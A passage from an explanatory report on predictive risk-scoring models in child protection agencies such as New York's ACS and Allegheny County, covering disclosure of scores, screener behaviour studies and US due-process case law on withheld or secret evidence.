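share of flags that are right = (t × r) / (t × r + f × (1 − r))

Here r is how common the outcome is, t is the share of true cases the model catches, and f is the share of other children it wrongly flags. When r is small, the second term in the denominator is large even if f is low, because most children don't have the outcome and could be wrongly flagged. If the designers halved the false alarm rate to 6 percent without missing any more true cases, about two flags in three would still be wrong.

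ACS reviews a smaller share of its cases than this threshold would flag, so its actual figure is probably higher than 21 percent. The analysts' statement implies that it is still below half.

The flag is still useful to ACS. If the unit checked 143 children at random, it would expect to find eight or nine of the 60, compared with the 30 found using the model. This can justify checking the flagged cases first, but not telling a caseworker or judge that the model has identified an abusive parent.

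An honest explanation to the Brooklyn mother must include both points. Using the example's figures, ACS could tell her that her case ranked high because its records resembled those of earlier cases, and that it later substantiated abuse for about one in five of the children it flagged. It should add that the ranking was not evidence of anything she had done. Telling her only that she was "high risk" would accurately describe the ranking, but she would almost certainly take it to mean that her child was likely to be abused. The unflagged families would also need a caution, since half of the 60 children are among them.

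The outcome data may not show whether a flag was correct. If a review prevents abuse, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. Anjana Samant of the ACLU told Vice that a flag could also pressure staff to substantiate a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Caseworkers do not see the score, which should limit this pressure, but they do know that a senior specialist is reviewing the case.

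The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the review involves. Kroll, an investigations company that monitored ACS for the state, argued in 2017 that the usual questions about false positives didn't apply to the agency's models because they were meant to offer families more services, not to select children for removal. Abdurahman treats this argument as a way to escape scrutiny. Kroll's argument is reasonable when a review only makes a caseworker complete missing paperwork. But calls to a child's teacher can embarrass a family and worry a parent, and a consultation with the agency's lawyers is not a service to the family.

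### How the model became public

Nothing that ACS gives parents during a case mentions the model, so the public has had to learn about it in other ways. The oldest source is a yearly list of automated tools that city agencies must report. The first list had 16 entries citywide, and in it ACS briefly noted the severe-harm model and a related one.

Local Law 35 of 2021 now requires agencies to report a tool if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps to make or carry out decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, safety, benefits or other interests. The latest inventory lists 86 tools from 19 agencies. ACS's entry on the severe-harm model describes the outcome, the number of reviews and the training data, and states that neither reviewers nor investigators see the scores. But it includes no list of variables, no accuracy figures and no results by race, and a parent cannot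 learn from it whether ACS flagged her case.

The city also relies on the agencies to describe their tools correctly. At a 2024 City Council hearing, Alex Foard of the Office of Technology and Innovation, which compiles the inventory, said that agencies certify their own reports and that the office had no mechanism to verify them all, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). The state comptroller returned to the subject in August 2026, and Smart Cities Dive reported that the technology office had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations and had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

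People who wanted more detail had to use the state's Freedom of Information Law. In December 2019 a requester asked ACS for all its documents on buying, training, using and funding predictive analytics. Nine months later, Abdurahman writes, the agency released three heavily redacted documents about its contracts with universities. It refused to release the algorithm, citing an exemption for records whose disclosure "could endanger the life or safety of any person". The court cases that Abdurahman cites on this exemption involve police records. It is hard to see how publishing a formula could put a child in danger, unless abusive parents could use it to avoid attention.

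The journalist Todd Feathers made two requests in 2021. The first, published as Feathers's *Safe Measures documentation* (2021), asked for the variables and validation studies of the models in Safe Measures, a dashboard that ACS was using to display predictions. After several extensions, ACS replied that it could find no such records. It may have read the request as covering only the dashboard, since Weiner and Chor's presentation had already outlined the variables. The presentation also included ACS's draft guidelines, which called for technical documents that outsiders could use to learn about each model's predictors, outcomes and performance.

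For the other request, Feathers's *Child welfare predictive analytics systems* (2021), ACS extended its deadline eleven times over about a year and a half. It then released twelve documents, including a draft paper on using the model to select cases for review, and withheld others as internal material. The Markup eventually obtained the technical audit through its own records request. The audit contains much of the substance of what ACS had earlier withheld, including the kinds of facts that affect a score, although it is not the algorithm itself.

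Parents seem unlikely to learn of a flag through family court. When ACS brings a case against a parent, it must give the parent's lawyer material from the investigation, a process called discovery. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in these cases, said that nothing in the discovery it receives "suggests or implies" the use of such tools. This is one organisation's experience, but several other lawyers whom The Markup contacted had never heard of the model. Flags are probably missing from discovery because of how ACS handles the scores. If neither the caseworker nor the reviewer has the score, it is unlikely to be in the investigation file, and the agency's own lawyers may not know about it either.

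The public listing does not seem to have reached many parents. Washington (2025) interviewed thirteen Black parents about their experience with ACS for *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*. Two knew the agency used algorithms, and none knew it used their own information to calculate a score. The sample is too small to represent the whole city, but these parents had a strong reason to find out. Bills before the state legislature and the City Council would go further than the inventory, and the state bill would require notice to the person affected.

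### Six models

The severe-harm model, which ACS now calls the ASAP Tool, is one of six tools in the latest inventory. Several of the others concern preventive services, such as counselling and parenting classes, meant to keep children out of foster care.

| Tool | First used | What it estimates | What ACS uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP Tool | May 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Choosing investigations for review |
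| Prevention Score Card | September 2021 | A confirmed report of maltreatment within 24 months of starting services | Grouping service providers by the risk of the families they serve, so that it can compare them fairly |
| Housing Prioritization | April 2023 | An application to a homeless shelter within 12 months | Helping to decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers |
| Caseloads Projection | July 2024 | The number of open investigations in each area over the next year | Assigning staff |
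| Service Utilization Model | January 2025 | A confirmed report within 24 months of the end of services | Finding low-risk families who have been in services for a long time |
| Family Team Conference Model | February 2025 | A confirmed report within 24 months, estimated about 100 days into services | Choosing which family meetings its specialists should attend |

Five of the six give scores to individual children or families. A low score matters in the Service Utilization Model, and a high score may help a family get a housing voucher, so a parent may want to know the score without wanting to dispute it.

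The Family Team Conference Model raises the question of disclosure most directly because the family attends the meeting. ACS says it wants families to take part meaningfully in discussions based on "clear, evidence-based information". The entry does not mention telling the family that the specialist is there because of a prediction.

Parents may also have supplied the information themselves. Washington found that an earlier ACS model, which predicted repeat maltreatment, took at least 70 of its data points from an assessment that caseworkers complete while a family is receiving services. The assessment covers coping, mental health and cognitive ability. A mother who describes her depression to get help may be adding to a later score, and she cannot consider that when deciding what to say if nobody tells her.

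### "No basis for a complaint"

ACS responds to most of these criticisms by saying that its staff make every decision. Kaufman told The Markup that staff decide on interventions and that a machine never does so directly. When the comptroller's auditors asked whether the public could complain about the model, the agency replied that "there would be no basis for a complaint", because the model only puts cases in order for staff to review.

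The first part of this answer seems correct. There is no evidence that ACS has removed a child because of a score, and withholding scores from investigators guards against the bias that Allegheny County also wanted to avoid.

ACS relies mostly on the model to choose 3,000 cases out of 50,000 for review. In the inventory, it classes the tool as "informative", the lowest of four levels of autonomy, at which an employee "uses or disregards the tool's outputs at will". The city's example is a case manager who sees a score along with other information and can ignore it. The reviewers never see the score, so they cannot weigh it or set it aside. A manager might look over the list before it reaches them, but ACS's entry does not describe such a step.

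A parent could therefore have a reasonable complaint about the selection even if every later decision was sound. For example, an error in her file might have led a specialist to tell the caseworker to phone her child's school. The caseworker could correct the file if the parent pointed out the mistake, but the parent would have no reason to look for it.

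## Why agencies withhold scores, and what happens when workers see them

New York City and Allegheny County both withhold risk scores from caseworkers to avoid biasing them. Officials have given several other reasons for not telling parents the scores, and some of those reasons are much weaker.

### An ethics review and the county's reply

Allegheny County's rule on access dates from an ethics review the county commissioned before launching its tool. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) argue that the county should judge the tool against the decisions screeners would make without it. Screeners without a score also misjudge families and draw conclusions from poverty, so a tool that makes fewer mistakes can be ethical even though it still makes some. They approved the tool on the conditions that experienced staff be free to disagree with a score, that any intervention that follows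 support the family and intrude as little as possible, and that the county keep monitoring the results.

Dare and Gambrill advise the county to give scores only to people who have suitable training and need them to protect children. They base this advice on the stigma of being identified as high-risk. The label burdens a family because of something that may never happen. Other people may misunderstand it, and the families who receive it often face disapproval already. Dare and Gambrill add that the burden could itself make harm to the child more likely. They also advise the county to teach staff not to treat a high-scoring parent as someone who has already hurt a child.

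Allegheny County adopted a rule that only workers with training and a direct need would have access to the scores, according to its Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017). Before the launch, the county gave screeners three hours of training with real reports and their scores, and told them that a score should never override their own judgement.

Dare and Gambrill seem to have had staff in mind, and they do not discuss whether a parent should be able to learn her own score. They claim that predictive models are more transparent than human judgement because an assessor can measure how often a model is wrong. This helps the county and its evaluators, but it does little for a parent who cannot get her score.

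They also rely heavily on the home visit. They are willing to accept that the county's records may overstate the risk in Black families, partly because a high score leads to a visit where a professional finds out the actual risk. The visit can correct an overstated risk only if the caseworker judges the family afresh, which is a good reason not to tell her the score beforehand.

### Confirmation bias

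Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. If a caseworker knows that the hungry seven-year-old's family scored 19, she might take an almost empty fridge in their home as neglect. Without the score, she might ask when the mother gets paid.

Evidence from Douglas County, Colorado, makes this worry credible. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of screening teams' meetings there in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* They found that workers questioned the model's score only when it disagreed with the team's own view. If investigators did the same, a high score would strengthen their existing suspicions.

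But caseworkers who can't see the score can still see the family's history, which produces most of the score. The Douglas County workers could often guess a score from the record. One said that when a family has 29 earlier reports, the score is "gonna be up there". A caseworker can form the same prejudice from the record without a number. Withholding the score protects the family only from the extra authority a number might give that history.

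Confirmation bias is also a better reason to delay the score than to never show it. The Allegheny software already locks a screener's own ratings before it displays the result. An agency could likewise show caseworkers the score only after they file the written risk and safety assessments that many places require. A caseworker surprised by the score could then go back to the mother and ask about the records behind it.

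Allegheny County has also kept a score from a judge. In Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in Pittsburgh, recalled a judge who demanded to know one family's score. The county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. A judge could give the number too much weight, but a judge who cannot see it also cannot ask whether the agency's staff gave it too much weight.

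### Reasons for not telling the family

Stigma justifies limiting who else learns a family's score, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the score from the family, because telling a mother privately does not reveal it to her neighbours or her child's school. She might still feel ashamed or angry. But the Hackneys heard only that they were "high-risk", and a label without an explanation probably hurts more than a score with one.

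Agencies also fear that parents will misunderstand the number. Bruce Noel, who oversaw Allegheny County's screeners, told the Associated Press that he was torn about sharing scores with families because the tool is so complex. A parent could easily take a score of 19 as an official finding that she had neglected her child.

Staff also misunderstand scores. One Douglas County worker said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means." Others admitted they hadn't read the training materials. The basic facts are simple enough that a parent could understand them as well as a worker could. At the time, a Douglas County child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance.

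Erin Dalton, the county's director at the time, gave a different reason. She worried that parents who saw their scores might stop seeking services they needed. This is a serious concern, because a parent who avoids drug treatment to keep her score down could put her child in more danger. But some parents already fear that using services will count against them. Some of Frank's clients asked her whether the county was watching them because they had used public assistance or community programmes, and she couldn't tell them.

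Accurate information would reassure some of these parents. Allegheny County DHS reported in 2019 that, under the first version of its tool, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. It would alarm others, because the ACLU's audit found that behavioural health records could raise a score. If parents avoid treatment because the county counts it against them, the cause is the county's use of those records, and secrecy only makes it harder for parents to find out about that use.

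#### Other people's records

Privacy is the best reason for not explaining a score fully. The Allegheny score draws on records about everyone named in a report, so a mother's score might be high because her former partner has been in jail or in drug treatment. Telling her about the treatment would reveal his medical history. Even the number alone could reveal something, since a mother who scored 18 with no record of her own might guess whose record was responsible.

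Dare and Gambrill recommended protocols for using information about people who are not the main concern of a call. The county replied that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns because screeners could already look up all the data, the county owned the data, and only the people who already used it would see the result. The last reason holds only while the county withholds the score, so the county would need the protocols if it began explaining scores to parents.

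Privacy does not prevent an agency from telling a mother that it used a score, or how her own records affected it. Families also know things about the other people in a child's life that the agency does not. One Douglas County team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight, and left out a new step-parent the child lived with part of the time. The mother could have told the team whether it was right about these living arrangements.

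#### Gaming and retaliation

Parents who knew what raised a score might try to lower it, but they could do little because most of the inputs are official records of past events. They could avoid public services in future, which is the concern Dalton raised.

Workers who enter the information have more opportunity than families to influence the score. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research on two states that used manual risk assessments. In one state, the score effectively decided the case, and some workers changed their entries, up or down, to get the result they thought was right. In the other, most workers ignored the score. Keeping scores from families would not have prevented workers from changing entries, which they seem to have done because the state gave them no open way to disagree.

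An explanation might also put somebody in danger. If it mentioned "a report from the school in March", a parent could work out who had called, and an angry parent might take it out on the child. Neither Dare and Gambrill nor the county's reply mentions this danger, although New York's child protection agency cited danger to life or safety when it refused to release its algorithm. An agency can reduce the danger by giving the number of earlier reports without their dates or sources. The caseworker has to discuss the current allegation with the parent anyway, and it will often reveal more about who called than the score does.

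Larimer County, Colorado, was unpersuaded by such arguments and called it unethical not to share scores with families.

### What withholding costs

Suppose a caseworker in Pittsburgh visits a family after a neighbour reported that the children were often outside in thin coats. The allegation is weak, so she may conclude that a high score prompted the visit. She could easily be wrong, since screeners have also sent many low-scoring reports for investigation. But she can't check the score, and she may imagine that the computer has definite information about the family. Seeing the score might worry her less than guessing at it.

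Nico'Lee Biddle, a therapist and placement specialist who worked for the county as a contractor, had the same problem. She could see the report and the decision but never the tool. She told the Associated Press that when she asked why families were originally referred for investigation, the response was "What does that have to do with now?" That response has some merit, because what happens to a family should depend on its present situation. But a worker who suspects an undisclosed reason for the investigation may be slower to close it, even if she finds nothing wrong.

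Withholding scores also makes errors harder to find. Allegheny County's software tries to match all the records that belong to one person, but it misses some duplicates, so a score can leave out records the county holds under a second identity number. The county has added a way for workers to report scores that look wrong. Parents know their own history best, but they can't report a wrong score because the county doesn't show it to them.

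The last drawback is that usually nobody in the family's home or the courtroom can answer questions about the score. Dalton argued that this matters little because a court has lawyers on both sides and decides on evidence. That is a fair point about the court's own findings. But Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher, told the Associated Press that any contact with an investigator raises the chance of removal. The evidence in court is about what happened to the child, so it may never show why the agency chose to investigate the family.

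### What screeners do when they see a score

Much of the argument depends on how strongly a score influences the people who see it. The best evidence comes from hotline screening.

#### Transcripts from Douglas County

Researchers filmed 52 screening meetings in Douglas County soon after it introduced its model. Eiermann and colleagues analysed the 41 usable recordings, in which teams discussed 207 reports for about 12 minutes each on average. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score. These teams reviewed and discussed the family's history and the new allegation, then reached a provisional decision before looking at the score.

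Workers took notice of very high and very low scores but largely ignored the ones in the middle, which one of them called "useless" because the team had to choose between investigating and not investigating. When a score contradicted their decision, they usually explained it away by saying that the model gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, or that it had no information about the family's present circumstances. One team closed a report about a child with a score of 19 after a worker noted that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had got home safely from school.

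The researchers found only two reports in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to close an unclear report of physical abuse but reconsidered the child's cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already reviewing the same child. Across all the reports, the score was not significantly associated with the decision.

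These workers resisted the score even though they could see it. But a score is not much of a check if workers accept it only when it agrees with them. Both changes led to more scrutiny, and the researchers describe no family who avoided an investigation because of a low score. The study covers one county during a transitional period, and the teams knew that researchers were watching.

#### The Colorado trial

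Grimon and Mills got a more encouraging result in another Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly divided 4,681 children, named in 2,832 reports, into two groups by household. Teams could see scores for only one group. A household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again. The researchers then used statewide hospital records to track what happened to the children.

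Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the group without scores, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For 11 percent of the children in the score group, a temporary fault kept teams from seeing the score when they tried to look it up. These children did about as well as those in the group without scores.

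The teams investigated high-scoring families about as often as they would have without the score, so the gains did not come from following it. Their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on family structure and recent changes, perhaps because the score had saved them from piecing together the history. The gains were largest in complicated cases where the workers were unsure.

Showing screeners the score may also have spared some low-scoring Black children's families an investigation. Teams without the score investigated these children far more often than other low-scoring children, whereas teams with it investigated the two groups at similar rates. Only 170 Black children took part, so this finding needs repeating elsewhere.

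Timing may explain some of the difference between the two counties. In the trial, teams looked up the score before they discussed what to do, while in Douglas County the team saw it only after reaching a view. Showing a score late protects independent judgement, but the score may then add little.

The trial can't settle whether investigators should see scores, because the investigators in it didn't see them. The model's designers also led the research programme that included the study, although the researchers preregistered the experiment.

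#### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

The technical fault in Allegheny County's tool created an accidental test of whether screeners would notice a wrong score. The software wrongly returned zeros when it looked up some of a family's records, which could make the score too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the displayed scores with the correct ones for reports that screeners had discretion over.

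Screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low, because a long history in a family's records is easy to notice when the score doesn't reflect it. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those with understated scores for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators, who did not see the scores, then opened cases for more than half of the understated group and 15 percent of the others.

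Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They sent on 66 percent of all the reports that the software marked for "mandatory" investigation, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting overstated ones.

A longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, from 2022, uses regression to adjust for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. A mistaken "mandatory" mark roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, but the estimate is so imprecise that there may have been no effect. When investigators visited the wrongly marked families, the odds that they opened or reopened a case were about a quarter of those for comparable families. The fault did not affect reports at random, so some of these differences may be due to differences between the families rather than the mistake.

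This study gives the clearest support for letting more people see the score. Screeners who had both the score and the records prevented many errors that would have occurred if the agency had acted on the score automatically. But they mostly caught errors that would have left a child without a visit. Parents have the strongest motive to catch errors that lead to unneeded visits, and the county does not show them the score.

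The county confirmed to the Associated Press that for more than two years the tool had sometimes displayed wrong scores, even though screeners could see them. Screeners saw a single number without the facts behind it, so they could override a score that looked odd without realising that many others were wrong for the same reason.

#### Morning and afternoon meetings

A score's influence can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation let screening teams see scores only in the morning. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person in one report. Teams that could see scores investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining cases down a less intrusive track. Scores did not change how teams handled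 higher-risk reports. The effects were small and weakened over time. Vaithianathan helped design the Allegheny tool, so she had no obvious reason to play down its influence.

### What happens when investigators' supervisors see it

Screeners choose whom to visit, and investigators can then recommend taking a child away. Few studies cover investigations, and their results are mixed. Eiermann (2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1 percent after agencies began using predictive models during investigations. The fall was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children.

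*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer randomised trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to a risk score alongside the usual records increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened.

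Allegheny County's policy therefore probably affects what happens to families, but it is hard to say whether it protects them. If the supervisors in Northampton County were right to act on the scores, a county that withholds them may be leaving some children in danger. The fall in later reports suggests they were right. But a child in foster care has left the household that people were reporting, so reports could fall even if some of the removals were unnecessary.

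A score that leads to removals also becomes harder to check. If a model predicts removal, as Allegheny County's does, and a supervisor recommends removal partly because of the score, the score helps cause the outcome it predicted, and the agency loses the blind test that Allegheny County relied on. A parent has a stronger reason to ask what the score was when supervisors see it, because it may have helped decide where her child lives.

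## What due process requires when a score is withheld

If supervisors see a risk score and the agency then takes a child into care, the parent can complain that the agency used a number against her that she had no chance to dispute. In the United States she would probably rely on the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states, counties and cities to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law.

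Due process usually means that the government must give notice of what it intends to do and why, let the person answer, and base its decision on reasons it is willing to state. The Supreme Court set out the fullest version in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which decided what a state must do before it stops someone's welfare payments. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) lists the requirements from *Goldberg*. The person must get notice of the reasons and a chance to question the witnesses against her and present her own case, with a lawyer if she wants one. An impartial official must then decide based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and must state the reasons and the evidence relied on.

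Reasons let people correct mistakes, such as an earlier report about a different family that was attributed to theirs. A judge reviewing the decision also needs the reasons, because without them the judge can check only the outcome. People also find it easier to accept a decision against them if they know the reasons for it. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court said that due process should reduce mistakes and leave people feeling that the government has treated them fairly.

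### The Mathews test

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition wrote that he seemed to have recovered, gave its reasons and invited him to respond. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The government stopped his payments anyway. Eldridge sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

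The Supreme Court ruled against him and set out the test that American courts still use to decide how much process a person is due. It has three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguard.

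The test works roughly like a cost-benefit calculation, although courts rarely put numbers on any of it.

Eldridge lost partly because he would receive full back pay if he won later, and partly because written medical reports usually settle such cases. But he had the agency's reasons, and could have had its evidence checked, before the payments stopped. The ruling lets the government postpone a hearing, but it gives much less support to an agency that withholds its reasons.

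In that case, recipients could not read the medical reports in their own files, but they could choose anyone, even a friend, to read the reports for them. The Court called this limitation "curious" but did not think it mattered. An agency that worries about how a mother will react to a risk score could likewise give the score to her lawyer.

#### The decision to investigate

Suppose a court applied the test to the decision to investigate the teacher's report about the hungry seven-year-old. The mother has a real interest in not having an official inspect her kitchen and question her child. The investigation also adds to the records the agency may use to compute her next score, but she keeps her child while it goes on.

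The risk of error is harder to judge. Most of the children agencies investigate are not victims, but an investigation that finds nothing is not necessarily a mistake, because agencies investigate to find out. A visit is more clearly an error if the agency would not have made it with correct information. In Allegheny County, for instance, a software fault wrongly marked some reports for "mandatory" investigation, and screeners sent on more than half of them. A parent who could see the records behind her score might have caught some of these errors.

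The government's interest weighs heavily against telling her beforehand. No large county could hold a hearing on every report it receives. Advance notice would also give an abusive parent time to hide evidence or frighten a child into silence. The test would almost certainly not require notice or a hearing before the visit.

Due process more strongly supports sending a letter after the investigation closes. By then there is little left to hide, the county has already stored the score, and the letter would cost little. The letter would come too late to prevent the visit, but the mother could correct her records before anyone reported her again.

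#### The decision to remove a child

The balance is very different when an agency wants to take the child away. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Supreme Court applied the Mathews test to the permanent termination of parental rights and required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Removal to foster care is meant to be temporary, but the Hackneys' daughter was still in care after more than a year, and no later payment could make up for that time.

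The risk of error is also greater than in Eldridge's case, because a judgement about neglect depends far more on the values of the person making it than a medical report does. Disclosing the score is a small burden, since a court will hold a hearing anyway and adding the score to the file takes almost no effort. In an emergency the agency may remove the child first, but the parent must then get a prompt hearing.

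If anyone who recommended the removal relied on the score, the test strongly favours disclosing it. This would probably apply in a county like Northampton, where supervisors see scores during investigations. If nobody relied on it, the agency can answer that the score was not part of the case.

### Does an investigation deprive anyone of anything?

A court applies the Mathews test only if the government has deprived someone of liberty or property. An agency would argue that an investigation deprives a parent of neither, because she still has her child and her home. Federal appeals courts have mostly agreed. In *Watterson v. Page* (1993), the First Circuit said that the right to family integrity does not include a right to be free from child abuse investigations. Families therefore have the least protection at the stage where American agencies use risk scores most.

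A parent might argue instead that a high score damages her reputation. For that argument to succeed under *Paul v. Davis* (1976), she must also have lost some legal right or status. Lawyers call this combination "stigma plus".

The Second Circuit's *Valmonte v. Bane* (1994) shows how a parent can meet this standard. In 1989 Anna Valmonte slapped her eleven-year-old daughter, who had been caught stealing. Someone at the girl's school called the hotline, and the county found "some credible evidence" of excessive corporal punishment and put Valmonte on the state's register of child abuse and maltreatment. A family court dismissed the case against her on condition that the family have counselling, but her name stayed on the register. Valmonte wanted to work in child care, where employers had to check the register and explain in writing any decision to hire someone listed on it.

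The court held that this was stigma plus because the register labelled Valmonte a child abuser and the law itself made her harder to employ. Applying the Mathews test, the court found the two sides' interests about equal and decided the case on the risk of error. Nearly 75 percent of people who asked to have their names removed eventually succeeded, half of them only after losing a job or the chance of one. The state argued that this showed its corrections worked, but the court saw it as evidence of how often the original listings were wrong.

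The 75 percent figure probably overstates the error rate for the whole register, since people with strong cases were presumably more likely to challenge their listing. But New York did not dispute the figure, and the standard of proof was very low. An official could list someone based on "some credible evidence" without weighing any evidence against the allegation. According to a case-law review published by HHS, the federal health department, many courts have since required at least a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not.

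Valmonte's victory would be of limited help to a parent whose score is withheld. A court would find little stigma in a number that only a call screener sees. Dare and Gambrill recommended restricting access in Allegheny County to protect families from stigma, but that restriction also weakens the family's best legal claim. The parent would also struggle to show the "plus", an effect on a legal interest beyond reputation. The county's software screens in high-scoring families by default unless a supervisor overrides it, much as New York made employers justify hiring someone on the register. But the court in Valmonte's case recognized a legal interest in her job prospects, and it rejected her argument that the register also affected her interest in raising her children.

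Other rulings have gone both for and against people challenging child protection records. In *Humphries v. County of Los Angeles* (2009), the Ninth Circuit ruled for parents whom California kept on its child abuse index, with no procedure for removal, after two state courts had cleared them. In *Hodge v. Jones*, the Fourth Circuit overturned a ruling that Maryland had violated parents' rights by keeping records of an investigation that cleared them. In a later case, a man called Endy challenged entries about him in California's child welfare case system, and the Ninth Circuit found his claim premature because he had not yet used a state procedure for disputing the allegations. A parent in Allegheny County could reply that no such procedure lets her dispute a score she cannot see.

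An official calculation can count as a deprivation if it sets what a person gets. Idaho uses software to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and the state cut some of those budgets in 2011. On appeal, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that people had a property interest in their benefits. Idaho's budgets were ceilings, so a lower figure meant less care. A risk score does not have a fixed consequence like this for a family.

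A parent who seeks a court order rather than damages may not have to wait until she has lost something. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas held that a realistic threat of losing a protected interest was enough. A family with a high score could try to use the agency's own model to show such a threat. In the Colorado trial county, a top score meant a nearly even chance of removal within two years. A court might answer that a prediction is not a threat, and that a judge must approve any removal. But the parent could not make her argument without first learning her score.

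### Evidence that only the decision-maker has seen

American courts distrust secret evidence once a protected interest is at stake. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an aeronautical engineer at a private company lost his security clearance, and therefore his job, after officials relied partly on confidential reports from people he could not question. The U.S. Supreme Court held that officials could not revoke his clearance this way without explicit authorisation from the President or Congress.

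The Court avoided deciding whether the Constitution would allow such a procedure if it were authorised, so the case is a weaker precedent than its facts suggest. A parent could still use its reasoning under state law to ask whether the legislature authorised the agency to use scores that families cannot see. Most child protection statutes predate these models, but a court might find that an agency's general power to screen reports is sufficient authorisation.

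The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gardner v. Florida* (1977) comes closer to a constitutional rule. A jury convicted Daniel Gardner of murdering his wife and advised a life sentence. The judge sentenced him to death instead, relying partly on a court-ordered background report with a confidential section that neither side's lawyers had seen. Three justices concluded that Florida had denied Gardner due process because he had no opportunity to deny or explain the information in that section.

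Florida gave four reasons for secrecy, and officials have offered close relatives of all of them for withholding risk scores.

| Florida's reason | Similar argument about risk scores |
|---|---|
| People will not confide in investigators without a promise of confidentiality | An explanation could reveal who reported the family |
| Disclosure would delay the case | Screeners have thousands of reports to handle |
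| Reading psychological evaluations could disrupt an offender's rehabilitation | Parents who see their scores may avoid services |
| Judges can be trusted to use secret information responsibly | Trained staff make every decision |

The three justices rejected all of these arguments. To the first, they replied that a promise of secrecy also encourages gossip, and that what an informant says in confidence may go unchecked. This applies more to hotline calls than to scores, but the calls become records that models count.

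The justices also said that even when there is good reason to withhold part of a report from a defendant, the appeal court must have the full report. They did not hold it against Gardner that his lawyer had never asked for the confidential section. That matters for parents because their lawyers usually don't know there is a score to ask for.

*Gardner* is a limited precedent. It was a death penalty case, and the justices who voted to overturn the sentence did not agree on why. It also concerned a judge who read the secret material. In *Alford v. Florida* (1978), a prisoner learned after his trial that a probation officer had given the judge undisclosed information before sentencing. Florida's highest court upheld the death sentence by four votes to three, reasoning that a judge can be aware of facts without considering them. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to take the case, which left the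 result in place without endorsing it. If a judge's awareness of secret facts does not always violate due process, a parent whose judge never heard of the score has an even harder case.

### A known score with a secret method

More recent cases concern calculations. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, the defendant knew his risk score but not how it was calculated. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high on all three of its scales. In ruling out probation, the judge cited the tool, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's history under supervision. The company that developed COMPAS treated the weights as a trade secret.

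Loomis argued that he could not check a score without knowing how the tool had calculated it. The court replied that he could challenge the result because he and the judge had the same report. The report also listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his number of arrests (12), and he could have corrected any wrong answers.

The court also barred judges from treating the score as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. It required sentencing reports to warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that studies have raised concerns about racial bias, and that the tool needs regular updating. The limit on how judges use the score is not very demanding. The trial judge had used the score to help rule out probation, but the court accepted the judge's later statement that the sentence would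 have been the same without it.

*Loomis* would be a poor defence of a withheld score, although agencies sometimes cite it to support secret methods. The court upheld the sentence largely because Loomis had seen the score and the answers behind it, whereas a parent in Allegheny County has seen neither.

#### Reasons a person can use

Idaho gave disabled residents more information about their budgets than Loomis received about his score, but they still could not tell why the state had cut their budgets. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012), the notice told people that the department calculated their budgets from an inventory of their needs. In a 2014 ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), Judge Lynn Winmill found this too general because the notice did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected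 each participant's budget".
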